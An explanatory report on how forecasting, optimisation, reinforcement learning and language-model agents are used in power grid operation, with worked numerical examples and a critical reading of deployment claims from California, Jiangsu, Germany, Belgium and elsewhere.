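Forecasting is the most established use of machine learning in grid operation. Operators used statistical demand forecasts long before neural networks were practical, so a learned model replaces an existing calculation without changing the rest of the control room.

Some of the recent progress comes from the weather forecasts that these models use. A conventional weather model solves equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture around the globe, which takes a supercomputer. A machine-learned weather model is trained on decades of past weather to predict the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead. Each prediction becomes the starting point for the next, so 40 steps make a ten-day forecast. Training takes a lot of computing, but each forecast takes only minutes. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has run such a model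 alongside its physics-based one since February 2025, and reported gains of up to 20% on some measures.

How much a better weather forecast improves a wind power forecast depends on the wind speed. At moderate speeds, a turbine's output grows with roughly the cube of the wind speed, so a wind forecast that is 10% too high overstates output by about a third. Once the turbine has reached full power, the same error makes no difference. In a severe storm, turbines shut down to prevent damage, so a small error in the forecast wind speed can make the power forecast wrong by a whole wind farm's output. Forecasters therefore train a second model on each site's records to convert weather into output.

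Satellite images are often more useful than a weather model for forecasting solar power over the next few hours. Software compares images taken a few minutes apart, works out how the clouds are moving and projects where their shadows will fall. Neural networks can also learn how clouds tend to grow and dissolve. Satellite forecasting helps with rooftop panels, which the operator cannot meter individually, because the images show the clouds above them. It also addresses a weakness of NESO's solar models, which are less accurate when conditions are changing.

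Operators' claims of improved forecasts depend heavily on the baseline. In 2019 NESO's predecessor, National Grid ESO, said that machine learning had improved its day-ahead solar forecasts by a third over its previous method. NESO's demand forecasts in July 2026 were much less accurate than usual, but this does not contradict the earlier claim, which covered only solar, because demand forecasts can get worse for other reasons. A fair test would run the old and new methods on the same days.

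Many newer forecasts give probabilities as well as a single figure. Suppose an operator wants to know how much reserve will be enough in 99 hours out of 100. Let f be the level that the model predicts and y the shortfall that then occurs. During training, the penalty is

0.99 × (y − f) if the shortfall exceeds the level

0.01 × (f − y) if it does not

A level 100 MW too low adds 99 points to the model's penalty, and one 100 MW too high adds 1. The model minimizes its penalty by setting levels that shortfalls exceed once in 100 hours. Learned weather models help because they need little enough computing to be run many times from slightly different starting conditions. When the runs diverge, the forecast is less certain and the level should rise.

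### From a better forecast to less reserve

The usual argument for better forecasts is that they let the operator hold less reserve. Suppose forecasts of supply have a standard error, a measure of the typical miss, of 500 MW, and the operator holds three times that, 1,500 MW, in reserve. A forecast that is 20% better has a standard error of 400 MW, so the same rule requires only 1,200 MW. If errors follow a bell curve, the shortfall exceeds the reserve in about 12 hours a year in both cases, so the operator can hold 300 MW less without reducing security.

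This calculation fails if the errors do not follow a bell curve. Suppose the standard error is 430 MW in 95% of hours but 1,200 MW in the other 5%, when fog or a storm front makes the weather hard to predict. The overall standard error is still about 500 MW, but 1,500 MW of reserve falls short in about 48 hours a year instead of 12.

Suppose a new model reduces the error in ordinary hours to 305 MW but does not reduce it in difficult hours. The overall standard error falls by 20%, to 400 MW. If the operator cuts its reserve to 1,200 MW in response, it will be short in about 70 hours a year, making the grid less secure even though the forecast is better on average.

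If the forecast identified the difficult hours in advance, the operator could hold 915 MW of reserve in ordinary hours and 3,600 MW in difficult ones, three times the standard error in each case. Reserve would again fall short in about 12 hours a year, but would average only 1,050 MW. In this example, knowing when the forecast is unreliable helps more than the 20% improvement in accuracy.

The distribution of real forecast errors can be far from a bell curve. NESO's largest demand error in July 2026, 4.1 GW, was five times its average error that month. If errors followed a bell curve, one that large would occur about once in 17,000 half-hourly forecasts, and a month has only about 1,500 of them.

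The calculation also fails when many forecasts are wrong in the same direction at once. If n wind farms each have a standard error of e, and r is the average correlation between their errors, the standard error of the total is

e × √(n × (1 + (n − 1) × r))

If 25 wind farms each have a forecast with a standard error of 100 MW, the standard error of their combined forecast is 500 MW when the errors are independent, because they largely cancel out. A correlation of only 0.1 raises it to about 920 MW. If the errors are perfectly correlated, it is 2,500 MW, and a typical error would exceed the 1,500 MW of reserve. Wind farms in the path of the same storm already have correlated errors, and if their forecasts also use the same weather model, a flaw in that model will affect all of them. Buying forecasts from several companies helps little if those companies all start from the same model.

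### A search for switching plans

Operators can check a forecast against what happened a few hours later. A recommended action is harder to judge, because nobody can observe how the grid would have behaved under a different action.

ToOp is one of the most advanced tools of this kind. Westerbeck and colleagues built this topology optimiser at Elia Group, which runs transmission grids in Belgium and Germany. They say it is, to their knowledge, the first full-scale industrial use of topology optimisation at a European transmission operator. Planners at two operators are still evaluating it.

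The first difficulty is time. Loading and preparing the grid data takes about seven of the 15 minutes available, and starting the program and displaying results takes another two. That leaves about six minutes, five of which the program uses to search for plans and check them. The larger of two test grids has 1,526 lines and transformers, and about 10¹⁹ possible plans with up to three substation changes and two line openings. The program tried 768,064 of them in three minutes.

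It ranks each plan by a penalty:

penalty = overload + 200 × lines overloaded now + 50 × lines overloaded after an outage

The overload is the sum, in megawatts, of how far each line would exceed its limit in the worst outage for that line. The program sorts plans into 552 groups by the number of lines opened, substations split and connections moved, and keeps the best plan in each group, so planners can see how much each extra operation reduces the overload. If it kept only the plan with the lowest penalty, they might receive one that needed dozens of switching operations.

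On the second test grid, the overload was 2,637 MW before any action. The best plan reduced it to 905 MW by opening two lines and splitting two substations. Another plan only opened two lines and reduced it to 918 MW. Westerbeck and colleagues expect operators to prefer the second plan, because the 13 MW difference is hardly more than a typical forecast error and every operation adds some risk.

On the first grid, no single action reduced the overload, but combinations of actions cut it from 1,269 to 160 MW. The simplest successful plans either split two substations or split one and opened two lines. A greedy program that tried one action at a time, like those that did well in Grid2Op, would have rejected the first step of each plan.

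A more exact calculation then checks the most promising plans for current and voltage limits. On the second grid, only 16.9% of the candidates passed. About a quarter failed because they didn't reduce the overloads or because they put more lines in danger, although the simplified model had shown an improvement. For many others, the exact calculation found no solution, which can be a sign of voltage collapse. The simplified model cannot detect this danger because it leaves out voltage.

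These results come from one moment on each grid, and Westerbeck and colleagues warn that results at other moments are very different. They measured overloads but not redispatch costs, so the savings are still unknown.

### Optimising switching and redispatch together

ToOp chooses switching actions first and leaves redispatch to a later planning stage. A German project that included all four of the country's transmission operators optimised switching and redispatch together, as Donkiewicz, Gaul and Lübbecke (2026) describe in *Integrated Topology and Redispatch Optimization of Real-World Power Transmission Systems*.

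Their program uses a main calculation to propose switching actions and new outputs for power stations, then checks the proposal against individual outages in separate calculations. If an outage would overload a line, its calculation returns a new constraint that rules out the proposal and others with the same fault. The program repeats this cycle until it can prove that no cheaper plan exists. The proof applies to a simplified model of power flow, so an operator still has to check the result with an exact model.

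The researchers tested an earlier version on 71 past days in Germany, hour by hour. The grid model had about 3,000 buses and 1,000 possible outages, and the program could open up to five lines but not reconfigure substations. The program reduced simulated redispatch volume by about 7% and took a median of 34 minutes of processor time per case.

That 7% is relative to a grid with no optimised switching. German planners already choose switching actions by hand, so the improvement over current practice could be much smaller. We also can't apply the 7% to Germany's whole congestion bill, because part of it pays for idle reserve plants. Donkiewicz and colleagues also found plans that cost less but required more redispatch, so volume and cost can move in opposite directions.

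In one forecast hour, two lines would carry 132% and 130% of their limits during the worst outage for each. The program split one substation into three parts, which reduced the loadings to 107% and 110%, and redispatch removed the remaining overloads. The simulated cost was 20.4% lower than with redispatch alone. However, after an outage, the voltages on either side of the opened switches would differ by 14.2 kilovolts, close to the study's limit of 15. Operators would still have to assess the plan before using it.

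The researchers also presented plans for seven cases to staff of the four operators. The staff considered all seven plausible at first sight, and all passed the exact power-flow check. But the staff said some actions might not be worth the effort, for example if they required coordination with a power station. The program counted the cost of redispatch but not this work. We can't infer much from seven selected examples about how often operators would accept the program's plans in daily use.

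Both tools recommend complicated actions without machine learning. ToOp uses genetic search, a method of random changes and selection, and starts afresh with each new grid state. The German program uses conventional optimisation. Neither is trained on data, so neither suffers from distribution shift in the usual sense, though both can still fail if the grid model or the forecast is wrong. They compete directly with reinforcement learning. Its main advantage in the simulator studies was speed, but planners who have 15 minutes do not need an answer in two milliseconds.

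### Reviewing outages in California

The California ISO, which runs the grid in most of the state, uses language-model agents to review planned outages. It is also the reliability coordinator for much of the western United States, so power plants and grid owners must tell it when they want to take equipment out of service. It receives more than 500 new requests a day for generators and 200 for transmission equipment, and about 3,000 outages are active at any time. Analysts spend a total of roughly 40 hours reviewing each day's outages.

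These figures come from *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, Khuhro's account of a 2026 conference panel where Gopakumar Gopinathan presented the California ISO's work. Khuhro is an executive at OATI, which built the software with the operator, so the account gives the operator's results as its supplier chose to report them.

Each night, one agent analyses more than 500 outage requests for the next day in under eight minutes. It checks how the outages appear in the grid model, looks for market effects, compares them with past outages and flags anything unusual. A second agent answers questions about operating procedures and cites the relevant passages. A third watches critical outages and warns staff when conditions change. Reviewers see the evidence for each recommendation and make the final decision, but they may not have time to examine the evidence properly.

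The eight minutes measure how fast the software works, not how much time it saves, because reviewers still have to read the results and Khuhro does not say how many hours they now spend. There is also no figure for the problems that the agents miss. If five requests a night contained a serious problem and the agents missed 5% of them, they would miss one about every four nights. Reviewers might catch it, but probably less often if they had started concentrating on the requests that the software flagged.

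When someone on the panel asked how to test for missed events, the advice was to compare the software with established methods, validate each use separately and keep people involved. This is sensible, but it doesn't provide a measured rate of missed events. The California ISO is taking a similar approach in a newer project, which explores using general-purpose forecasting models to predict how much spare capacity each area will have. It is comparing these models with classical methods before drawing conclusions.

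Another speaker, Alex Anderson of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, said that language models produce types of grid data that do not exist, and that some reply in the wrong database language. This weakness also appeared in the benchmark tests. The laboratory's remedy is to store grid data in a standard format and have agents call conventional power-flow solvers. Agents can still make errors if that data is out of date.

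### The voltage controller in Jiangsu

The Jiangsu controller came closest to giving reinforcement learning direct control of a transmission grid. *On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation* (Diao, Shi and colleagues, 2020) describes its installation in November 2019 at the control centre of State Grid Jiangsu, the provincial grid company, which paid for the work.

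Every five minutes, the controller received a snapshot of the grid that supplies the city of Zhangjiagang. This part of the grid has 45 substations, about 100 lines and 12 generators in five power stations. The controller then chose new voltage settings for the generators in under 20 milliseconds. The settings were meant to reduce energy losses by at least 0.5% while keeping voltages between 97% and 107% of their nominal value and all lines within their limits.

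The published results cover 7,249 snapshots from early December 2019 to mid-January 2020. The controller found valid settings for 99.41% of them and reduced losses by an average of 3.6%. In 1,019 snapshots, at least one voltage was outside its limits. The controller brought all voltages within limits in 1,014 of these and reduced the violations in the other five.

However, the paper does not show that anyone applied these settings to the grid. Diao and colleagues describe the results as numerical simulations on real snapshots, and calculated the effect of each action with a power-flow program. They mention closed-loop control only as a pilot project then under way, in which the controller would switch capacitors and reactors in a small zone. *Grid Mind*, a set of slides by two of the developers, Shi and Wang (2019), puts a step called "Supervisor Verification" between the suggested action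 and the grid. It presents the software as an assistant to operators in the medium term and as the core of an operating "robot" only in the long term. "Deployed in the control center" therefore seems to have meant something close to shadow mode.

A closed-loop controller would have needed a plan for the remaining 0.59% of snapshots. At 288 decisions a day, it would have lacked a valid answer once or twice a day. The snapshots also cover only about 60% of the five-minute intervals in the six weeks, and Diao and colleagues do not explain the gap. If the missing intervals had bad data, the controller's success rate over the whole period would be lower.

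A follow-up study by several of the same researchers, *Rethink AI-based Power Grid Control* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2020), raises doubts about how much reinforcement learning contributed. Using 10,433 snapshots from the same control centre, taken between January and March 2020, they compared the reinforcement learning controller with random choice and with imitation learning. For imitation learning, they trained a network to copy random settings that had worked in a simulator. The table shows results on 1,000 test cases.

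| Method | Cases not solved | Average attempts per case |
|---|---|---|
| Random settings | 13 | 12.0 |
| Reinforcement learning, with some randomness | 16 | 2.9 |
| Reinforcement learning, no randomness | 22 | 1 |
| Imitation learning | 21 | 1 |

Random settings solved the most cases but needed 12 attempts on average. No operator would try that many random settings on a real grid, but a simulator can easily run 12 power-flow calculations within a five-minute cycle, and only the setting that works needs to go further. Learning reduced the number of attempts but did not solve any problems that a simple search could not.

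Imitation learning did about as well as reinforcement learning and took much less training. Zhou and colleagues suggest this is because almost every case can be solved in one step, so there is little need for a method designed to plan long sequences of actions. They also found that random search could not solve about 1.4% of all the snapshots, probably because changing the voltage settings at power stations was not enough. An operator would have to use other equipment in those cases.

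Development continued, but later work does not establish whether the software ever acted alone. *Perspectives on Soft Actor–Critic (SAC)-Aided Operational Control Strategies for Modern Power Systems* (2025) describes a similar controller in a provincial control centre in East China. In tests, the controller corrected every voltage violation within two attempts. When reducing losses was also an objective, it cut them by about 1%.

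The same study extended the method to overloaded lines, using 51,891 snapshots from January to July 2020. The controller adjusted the output of up to 150 generators to keep five important transmission corridors below 90% of their limits. It succeeded within three attempts and changed output by no more than 5%. When it had to protect every major line in the province, it took up to four attempts and changed output by up to 8%.

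The control centre already had conventional automatic voltage control, and the study describes testing the new controller's actions "on top of" it. That baseline is harder to improve on than an uncontrolled grid, which may help explain why the loss reduction was smaller than in Jiangsu, although the grids also differ. According to the study, a power-flow program checks each action before "actual implementation". The study does not report how many actions, if any, reached the grid, or whether a person approved them.

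None of these papers reports results from the closed-loop pilot in Jiangsu, so its outcome is unknown. Di Shi, one of the original developers, was the lead author of the 2024 study with ISO New England. In it, Shi and colleagues called the practical use of reinforcement learning in power systems "nascent" and said that there was little research on it in complex real-world settings. This would be surprising if the pilot had run successfully in closed loop for a long time and its developers were free to publish the results.

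### How far closed loops have gone

Closed-loop voltage control is well established. France, Italy and China have used conventional systems with three levels. Regulators at individual power stations react within seconds, regional controllers adjust the regulators' targets over several minutes, and a central optimiser revises the regional targets every 15 minutes or more. A learned controller would therefore replace software that already keeps voltages within limits, so it should be judged on whether it does this better.

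Engineers can trace a conventional controller's actions to its model and settings. That model may be out of date, which is one of the main arguments for learning from data instead. With learning, the Chinese controllers did not have to solve an optimisation problem every few minutes, but they still needed a detailed, accurate grid model because they trained in a simulator and a power-flow program checked their actions.

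Some projects in China may be more ambitious. Xinhua Silk Road's *State Grid Zhejiang pilots adaptive dispatch system to enhance grid regulation* (2026) announced a pilot in June 2026. But an "adaptive dispatch system" could be anything from a forecasting tool to automatic control, and a pilot may cover only a small part of a grid. The announcement is evidence of interest in such software, but it does not establish that a learned system has closed-loop control.

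Researchers still describe the obstacles much as they did when the Jiangsu controller was new. *Reinforcement Learning for Power-Flow Network Analysis* (2026) calls deployment "challenging" because of safety constraints, the large amount of training required and the need to perform well in rare emergencies. Six weeks of ordinary operation, as in Jiangsu, provide little evidence of how a controller would perform in such emergencies. If a certain kind of emergency occurs once a year on average, a six-week trial has about an 89% chance of not including one.

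It is hard to tell how many control rooms have tried such software and abandoned it, because operators and vendors decide which projects to publicise, and a vendor has little reason to describe a tool that its customer switched off. Suppose 20 operators each test a tool that makes no difference, and chance variation gives their results a standard deviation of 5%. The best of the 20 results will typically show an improvement of about 9%. If only that operator publishes, the tool will appear to work.

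A deployment report is still good evidence on some points that simulations cannot address. The California account shows that agents can work with an operator's real outage records and fit into a nightly routine. The ToOp evaluation found that loading the grid data takes more than twice as long as searching for a plan, which a benchmark with prepared data would not show. The German workshops revealed a cost that the optimiser had left out.

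Such reports are much weaker evidence that the software makes the grid safer or cheaper. To provide stronger evidence, an operator would need to publish every recommendation over a fixed period, including those that staff rejected, and compare the results with those of the previous method on the same days. For a closed-loop system, it would also need to record each time the software had no valid answer or a person took over. The published results for the Jiangsu controller omit even the number of actions that reached the grid.

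## Batteries, chargers and flexible loads that act without an operator

Machine-learning software rarely acts alone in control rooms, but batteries, car chargers and some data centres already change their power use without a person approving each change. Most fast decisions follow fixed rules, while forecasts and optimisers guide the slower ones. A single device is usually too small to endanger the grid, so the main hazard is many devices doing the same thing at once, which can happen without any AI.

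| System | What fixed rules set | What software forecasts, optimises or learns |
|---|---|---|
| Battery responding to frequency | How much power to add or absorb at each frequency | Nothing |
| Battery trading energy | Limits on power and stored energy, and reserve already sold | Future prices and when to charge |
| Virtual power plant | Limits set by each device and its owner | How much each home will use and which devices to call on |
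| Flexible data centre | Which computing jobs may slow down, and by how much | How much power each job uses and which jobs to slow |

### How a battery responds to a disturbance

A grid battery connects through an inverter that measures frequency many times a second. In a common design, the battery changes its output in proportion to the deviation:

change in output = rated power × (f0 − f) / R

Here f0 is the normal frequency, f is the measured frequency, and R is the frequency deviation at which the change in the battery's output equals its full rating. If a 100 MW battery has an R of 1 Hz, it adds 20 MW when frequency falls from 50 to 49.8 Hz. Real batteries usually ignore very small deviations. The battery does this without a forecast or a message from the control room.

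The Hornsdale Power Reserve in South Australia is the best-known early example. The state government chose the energy company Neoen and Tesla to build it after a statewide blackout in 2016, according to Neoen's *Hornsdale Power Reserve Expansion Project Summary Report* (2024). On 25 August 2018, Queensland separated from the rest of the eastern Australian grid, where frequency then fell. Hornsdale switched from charging at 38 MW to discharging at up to 44 MW. A few seconds later, South Australia's own link to the grid failed, frequency in the state rose, and the battery switched to charging at up to 62 MW. These figures come from Renew Economy's *How the Tesla big battery kept the lights on in South Australia*. The second swing was 106 MW, more than the battery's 100 MW rating, because a battery can go from supplying power to absorbing it.

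The Hornsdale battery responded as intended, but it couldn't protect the whole grid. The Australian Energy Market Operator's *Queensland and South Australia system separation on 25 August 2018* (2019) describes how the mainland grid split into three parts, each with its own frequency. The Australian Energy Regulator reported that automatic load shedding in New South Wales and Victoria interrupted 997 MW of supply, including 904 MW at two smelters. After an earlier failure at the Loy Yang coal station, many other generators responded alongside the battery, as the Australian Energy Council's *SA's Big Battery* shows.

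Evidence from later disturbances is less detailed. Hornsdale's owner, Neoen, says in a statement published in Energy-Storage.News' *Australian Energy Market Operator says Hornsdale Power Reserve failed* that the battery also reduced the severity of disturbances in early 2020 and May 2021. Neoen has since tested settings that imitate the inertia of a spinning rotor, so that the battery also responds to how quickly frequency is changing. It compared the battery's recorded response in a grid event with the response a computer model predicted.

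### How software decides when a battery charges

Most of the time there is no emergency, and bidding software uses the battery to earn money from price differences. Suppose a battery returns 90% of the energy it takes in, and wear costs €20 for each megawatt-hour it delivers. If it charges at €30 per megawatt-hour, it has to sell at more than 30 / 0.9 + 20, or about €53, to make a profit.

A simple program charges the battery when the electricity price is below one fixed level and discharges it when the price is above another. A more advanced one forecasts prices for the next day or so, calculates the most profitable schedule, and recalculates it as new data arrive. Researchers have also trained reinforcement learning controllers to decide when to charge and discharge. Vendors publish little about how their commercial bidding software works, so it is hard to know how many batteries use machine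 learning to make these decisions and how many use it only for forecasts.

The software also has to reserve power and energy for services the battery has sold in other markets. If a 100 MW battery has sold 60 MW of frequency response, it can discharge at no more than 40 MW for other purposes, and it needs enough stored energy to deliver the 60 MW if called on. In July and August 2019, Hornsdale offered a response that it failed to deliver when a coal plant disconnected. A court later imposed a penalty of A$900,000, according to Energy-Storage.News' *Hornsdale Power Reserve issued with penalty for failure to deliver contingency services*. A market offer is weak evidence that a battery will respond, so operators need to test the battery's controls.

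### Virtual power plants

A virtual power plant is a group of small devices, such as home batteries, chargers and water heaters, that one company directs as if they were a single power station. The company's software collects readings from each device over the internet, forecasts how much energy each household will need, and sends instructions to charge or discharge. Owners agree to this control in advance and do not approve each instruction. Fixed limits usually stop the software from draining a battery below a level the owner has chosen.

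Some planned virtual power plants are large. The South African company Plentify plans to combine more than 160,000 home batteries with a total capacity of 2.7 gigawatt-hours, or about 17 kilowatt-hours each (Colthorpe, 2026, *South Africa*). In the United States, Google has agreed to fund a 100 MW plant on the PJM grid, which serves several eastern states, according to Utility Dive's *Virtual Power Plants*.

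There is less evidence of how much power virtual power plants deliver than of how large they are. *More than 7,000 home batteries orchestrated to help meet demand peak* (Parkinson, 2026) reports that software directed the batteries to help meet peak demand during a heatwave in December 2026. If each battery supplied 5 kW, the total would be 35 MW. But many home batteries discharge in the evening anyway. If each would have supplied 1.5 kW without an instruction, the virtual power plant added only about 25 MW. To measure delivery, a company has to estimate what every home would otherwise have done, and it has an incentive to choose an estimate that makes its contribution look larger. Experts interviewed for *VPP value proposition expands to affordability, reliability and resilience* (Martucci, 2026) list good metering, adequate pay and customer protection among the conditions for wider participation.

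### Data centres that cut their load on request

AI data centres are among the fastest-growing loads on the grid, but they can delay some of their work. *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues, 2025) describes a May 2025 trial in which the company Emerald AI tested software for this on 256 graphics processors in Phoenix, Arizona. The trial team placed each job in one of four classes, based on how much slowdown users of such jobs typically accept. Jobs in the strictest class could not slow down, while those in the most flexible could lose up to half their speed over several hours. The software predicted how much power each job would use under different limits. It then lowered the processors' power limits, paused jobs or gave them fewer processors.

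During two periods of peak demand, the cluster cut its power by 25% for three hours. It took 15 minutes to reduce its load and another 15 to restore it. The load then stayed below its earlier level, which matters because a data centre that catches up on delayed work all at once could create a new peak. In 33 experiments, the software met every power target and kept every job within its permitted slowdown, but 33 successes are too few to rule out a failure rate of one in 20.

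A later trial in London was harder because the software did not know when jobs would start or finish. Williams, Colangelo and colleagues (2026), in *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers*, tested a 130 kW cluster over five days. The utility National Grid and the research institute EPRI sent the cluster 22 requests, some with no warning, with more than 200 power targets in total, and it met every target. In a replay of a 2019 lightning strike that disconnected generators, it cut its load by about 30% within 40 seconds. In other tests, it sustained cuts of 10% to 40% for two to ten hours.

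A 40-second response is too slow to stop the initial fall in frequency after a power station fails, but fast enough to replace some slower reserves. The London trial cut demand by only about 39 kW, roughly what six car chargers draw. Neither trial tested a large data centre's cooling and backup systems at full scale. Most of the people who wrote up both trials work for Emerald AI, which developed the software.

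Williams and colleagues also moved work from a cluster in Virginia to one in Illinois. The Virginia cluster reduced its power for three hours, and the Illinois cluster drew 3.1 kW more. Users in Virginia would have waited about 30 milliseconds longer for a response to begin. The summary calls this "live inference traffic", but a benchmarking program generated the requests. Moving work also moves its demand for power, so it helps only if the second grid has capacity to spare.

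Colangelo and colleagues cite estimates that the United States could connect up to 100 GW of new data centres without extensive new infrastructure if they cut their power by about 25% for up to 200 hours a year, or about 2% of the time. In September 2026, Emerald AI, Google and NVIDIA formed an alliance to promote flexible data centres (Parker, 2026, *Emerald AI, Google and NVIDIA Launch Alliance*). That summer, however, utilities and data-centre companies were still looking for common operating guidelines (Trabish, 2026, *Data centers are ready to negotiate flexibility for speed*). These guidelines would also need to cover unplanned behaviour, since data centres can disconnect suddenly during a fault.

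### The German 50.2 Hz problem

A setting that is harmless in a few devices can become dangerous when many share it. Germany's technical rules once required solar inverters to disconnect when grid frequency reached 50.2 Hz. This made little difference while solar output was small, but by about 2011 so many inverters had the setting that a modest surplus of power could have disconnected them all at once and turned the surplus into a severe shortage.

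*Grid-related ancillary services*, from the German economics ministry (BMWi), compares the solar capacity at risk of sudden loss with 9 to 13 large power stations. The reserve on the whole European grid could cover a loss of 3 GW. If a large station produces about 1 GW, the solar loss would have been three to four times that amount.

Engineers recommended changes to about 315,000 solar systems larger than 10 kW, according to *Retrofitting of PV systems to solve 50.2 Hz problem planned* (2011). Most needed only new software or a changed setting, but someone had to visit each site. FNN's *Study on the 50.2Hz problem* (2011) estimated the cost at €65 million to €175 million, or roughly €200 to €550 per system, excluding some administrative costs. The German government ordered the work in July 2012, and installers had refitted 200,000 systems by August 2014. The work ran late partly because it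 involved network companies, owners, installers and manufacturers, according to pv magazine's *Germany retrofits 200000 PV installations to meet 50 Hz requirement* (2014).

The replacement rule reduces output gradually as frequency rises. Suppose 10 GW of solar power is running and each inverter cuts its output by 40% for every hertz above 50.2. At 50.3 Hz, the total falls by 400 MW instead of the full 10 GW. Clean Energy Wire's *Solar power poses no risk to German grid stability* reports that gradual reduction has been mandatory for new inverters across Europe since 2018 and has helped to stabilise frequency in real disturbances.

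NS Energy reported that, even after the refit, other small generators still shared a setting that disconnected them when frequency fell to 49.5 Hz, which would have worsened an existing shortage.

### A million car chargers

Electric cars could cause the same problem if their chargers respond to the same clock or price. If a million 7 kW chargers start together, demand jumps by 7 GW. On the 50 Hz grid from the first example, whose rotors store 200,000 megawatt-seconds, frequency would begin to fall at almost 0.9 Hz per second. If the chargers start at random times over ten minutes, demand rises by just under 12 MW per second. The operator still has to supply 7 GW by the end, but other plants have time to respond, particularly if the increase comes at the same hour every night.

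In Britain, *The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* (2021) requires new private chargers to wait a random time of up to 600 seconds by default. They must also support delays of up to 1,800 seconds, and a company must be able to change the maximum remotely. With the longer maximum, the million chargers would add just under 4 MW per second.

The random delay also offsets the tendency of many cars to start charging at 10 p.m. The same regulations encourage this by requiring chargers, by default, to avoid peak hours, defined as 8 to 11 a.m. and 4 to 10 p.m. on weekdays.

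The delay does not apply to chargers while they provide a demand-response service, according to the manufacturer myenergi's *Smart charge point regulations explained*. The exemption is understandable, because a charger that waits ten minutes is of little use to an operator who needs help within seconds. But it removes this protection from centrally controlled chargers, which one faulty instruction could switch all at once, so the company that controls them has to spread the load itself.

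### Can independent controllers fall into step?

Companies that train their software independently can still charge their batteries in the same hour, because they respond to the same price, use the same weather forecast or buy from the same vendor. Whether this overloads the grid depends partly on how the market reacts.

Hirth (2026), in *The overlooked price feedback*, simulated 100 German homes on one local grid, half of which had a battery and paid the hourly market price. When prices were fixed in advance, the batteries all charged in the cheapest hours, and the local peak rose by 83%. But if batteries across the country charge at the same time, their demand raises the price in those hours, so some charge at other times. When Hirth included this effect, the local peak fell by 6%.

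Hirth's *Smart Charging Without Rebound Peaks* (2026) found a similar contrast for electric cars. The local peak rose by 260% with fixed prices but by only 5% when prices responded. Of the 38 earlier simulations it reviews, 34 assumed fixed prices, so many published warnings are probably exaggerated. However, the cars also raised consumption by 18%, and the 5% leaves out the proportional growth in the peak. The peak load on the local transformer therefore rises by nearly a quarter.

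These results also depend on electricity retailers correctly predicting how their customers' devices will respond, and Hirth notes anecdotal evidence that they do not yet do so. If one hour is slightly cheaper, many identical batteries may all shift their charging to it. Once retailers expect this, that hour becomes the most expensive, and the batteries shift again. Local peaks can also remain where one neighbourhood has far more cars or batteries than average, because its demand barely affects the national price.

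Five of the six studies of real electric car charging that Hirth reviews found a new local peak in demand under at least one tariff. In a British field experiment with 708 home batteries, electricity was cheapest from 2 to 5 a.m., and average household demand at 2 a.m. rose to about 40% above the previous evening peak. The tariff's hours were fixed, so the price could not rise when the batteries started charging.

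Hourly simulations miss what happens within minutes. *Herd Behavior in Decentralized Balancing Models* (Bruninx, Decuyper and colleagues, 2026) studies this shorter timescale in Belgium, where market companies pay or receive an imbalance price when their actual supply and demand differ from their plans. The system operator, Elia, publishes an estimate of this price every minute, with a delay of about two minutes. A company can earn money by deviating from its plan in the direction that helps the grid.

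Suppose the grid is short of 100 MW and the price is high. Batteries with a total power of 300 MW all discharge, creating a surplus of 200 MW. Two minutes later the published price has dropped, so they all charge, and the shortage becomes 400 MW. If the batteries spend equal time in each state, the average is still a shortage of 100 MW, so a meter that records only the average for each quarter-hour does not show the swings.

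Bruninx and colleagues simulated batteries that followed fixed price thresholds, using Belgian market data from 2023. With 200 MW of batteries, the operator's balancing costs fell by about 12.5%. The benefit shrank as more batteries were added, and from 450 MW costs were higher than with no batteries. The minute-by-minute imbalances grew while the quarter-hour averages hardly changed. The batteries still made a profit when they raised the operator's costs, so their owners had no financial reason to stop.

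The simulated batteries did not learn, and learning could either reduce or worsen the swings. The more cautious batteries, which waited for more extreme prices, earned more than the medium-risk group once the total reached 100 MW. A controller could learn from this to be more cautious, which would dampen the swings. But one small battery has almost no effect on the price, so its controller is unlikely to learn that a thousand similar batteries together have a large one. A controller trained on past prices also faces distribution shift when many others adopt the same strategy. *Insights from Game Theory into the Impact of Smart Balancing* (2025) models learning and warns that such reactions can cause large swings in the use of reserves. Its model has only two players, each choosing whether to respond, so it doesn't show how thousands of different controllers would behave.

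After Belgium changed its imbalance price in 2012, generators at greenhouses began to respond and provided up to 200 MW of support, according to Tolstrup, Úbeda and Hebb (2026) in *Study on passive balancing and publication of price information*. *Speculative Imbalance Positions by Non-Physical Traders* (2026) reviews research which found that companies in Germany reduced both the volume of balancing and the largest imbalances by reacting to the latest published imbalance. But Tolstrup and colleagues warn that batteries can wait until the last minutes of a quarter-hour, when the price is more certain, and then cause large deviations by reacting together. The market data do not show whether any of these companies used learned controllers.

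A shared vendor creates a more direct risk. The batteries in Plentify's planned virtual power plant all come from the manufacturer Deye. If each can charge or discharge at 5 kW, a faulty update or an attack that switched all 160,000 from discharging to charging would raise demand by 1.6 GW, too quickly for market prices to correct.

### Remedies and their costs

Elia is considering limits on how quickly batteries may change their output. In the example with a 100 MW shortage, suppose the 300 MW of batteries can together increase their output by only 50 MW per minute. They cover the shortage after two minutes, but the published price does not reflect this for another two minutes. By then they are discharging at 200 MW, so the surplus is 100 MW instead of 200 MW. But the batteries would need six minutes to reach full output, so emergency frequency response would have to be exempt.

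Random delays work well for car charging, where a few minutes rarely matter. They cost more in a market where prices change every 15 minutes. A battery that waits a random time of up to ten minutes loses five minutes on average, a third of the time it could have earned that price.

Giving devices different settings can spread out their response, but modest differences may not be enough. The batteries in Bruninx and colleagues' study were set to three levels of caution and still overshot. Greater variety would also make the fleet harder for an operator to model and test.

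Changing the price signal has had mixed results. One of the formulas that Bruninx and colleagues tested averages the prices of different reserves, which makes extreme prices rarer. It gave the lowest costs with 300 MW or more of batteries, but gave companies a weaker reason to help balance the grid when there were few batteries. The Dutch operator TenneT increased the delay on its balance data from two minutes to five. According to the energy software company Spectral, quarter-hours in which TenneT had to correct in both directions remained just as common, and TenneT reversed the change. TenneT had also joined a European reserve market, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the delay.

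National prices cannot prevent every local overload. *LS-netcongestie door kortetermijnmarktprikkels* (2025), by the Dutch consultancy CE Delft, estimates that devices correcting a national imbalance could create extra peaks on a neighbourhood's grid in about 200 quarter-hours. The local network company cannot predict these peaks because the price signals arrive only shortly beforehand. *A congestion-dependent imbalance pricing mechanism for regions allowing passive balancing* (2025) proposes prices that also reflect congestion, but this requires better data about local networks.

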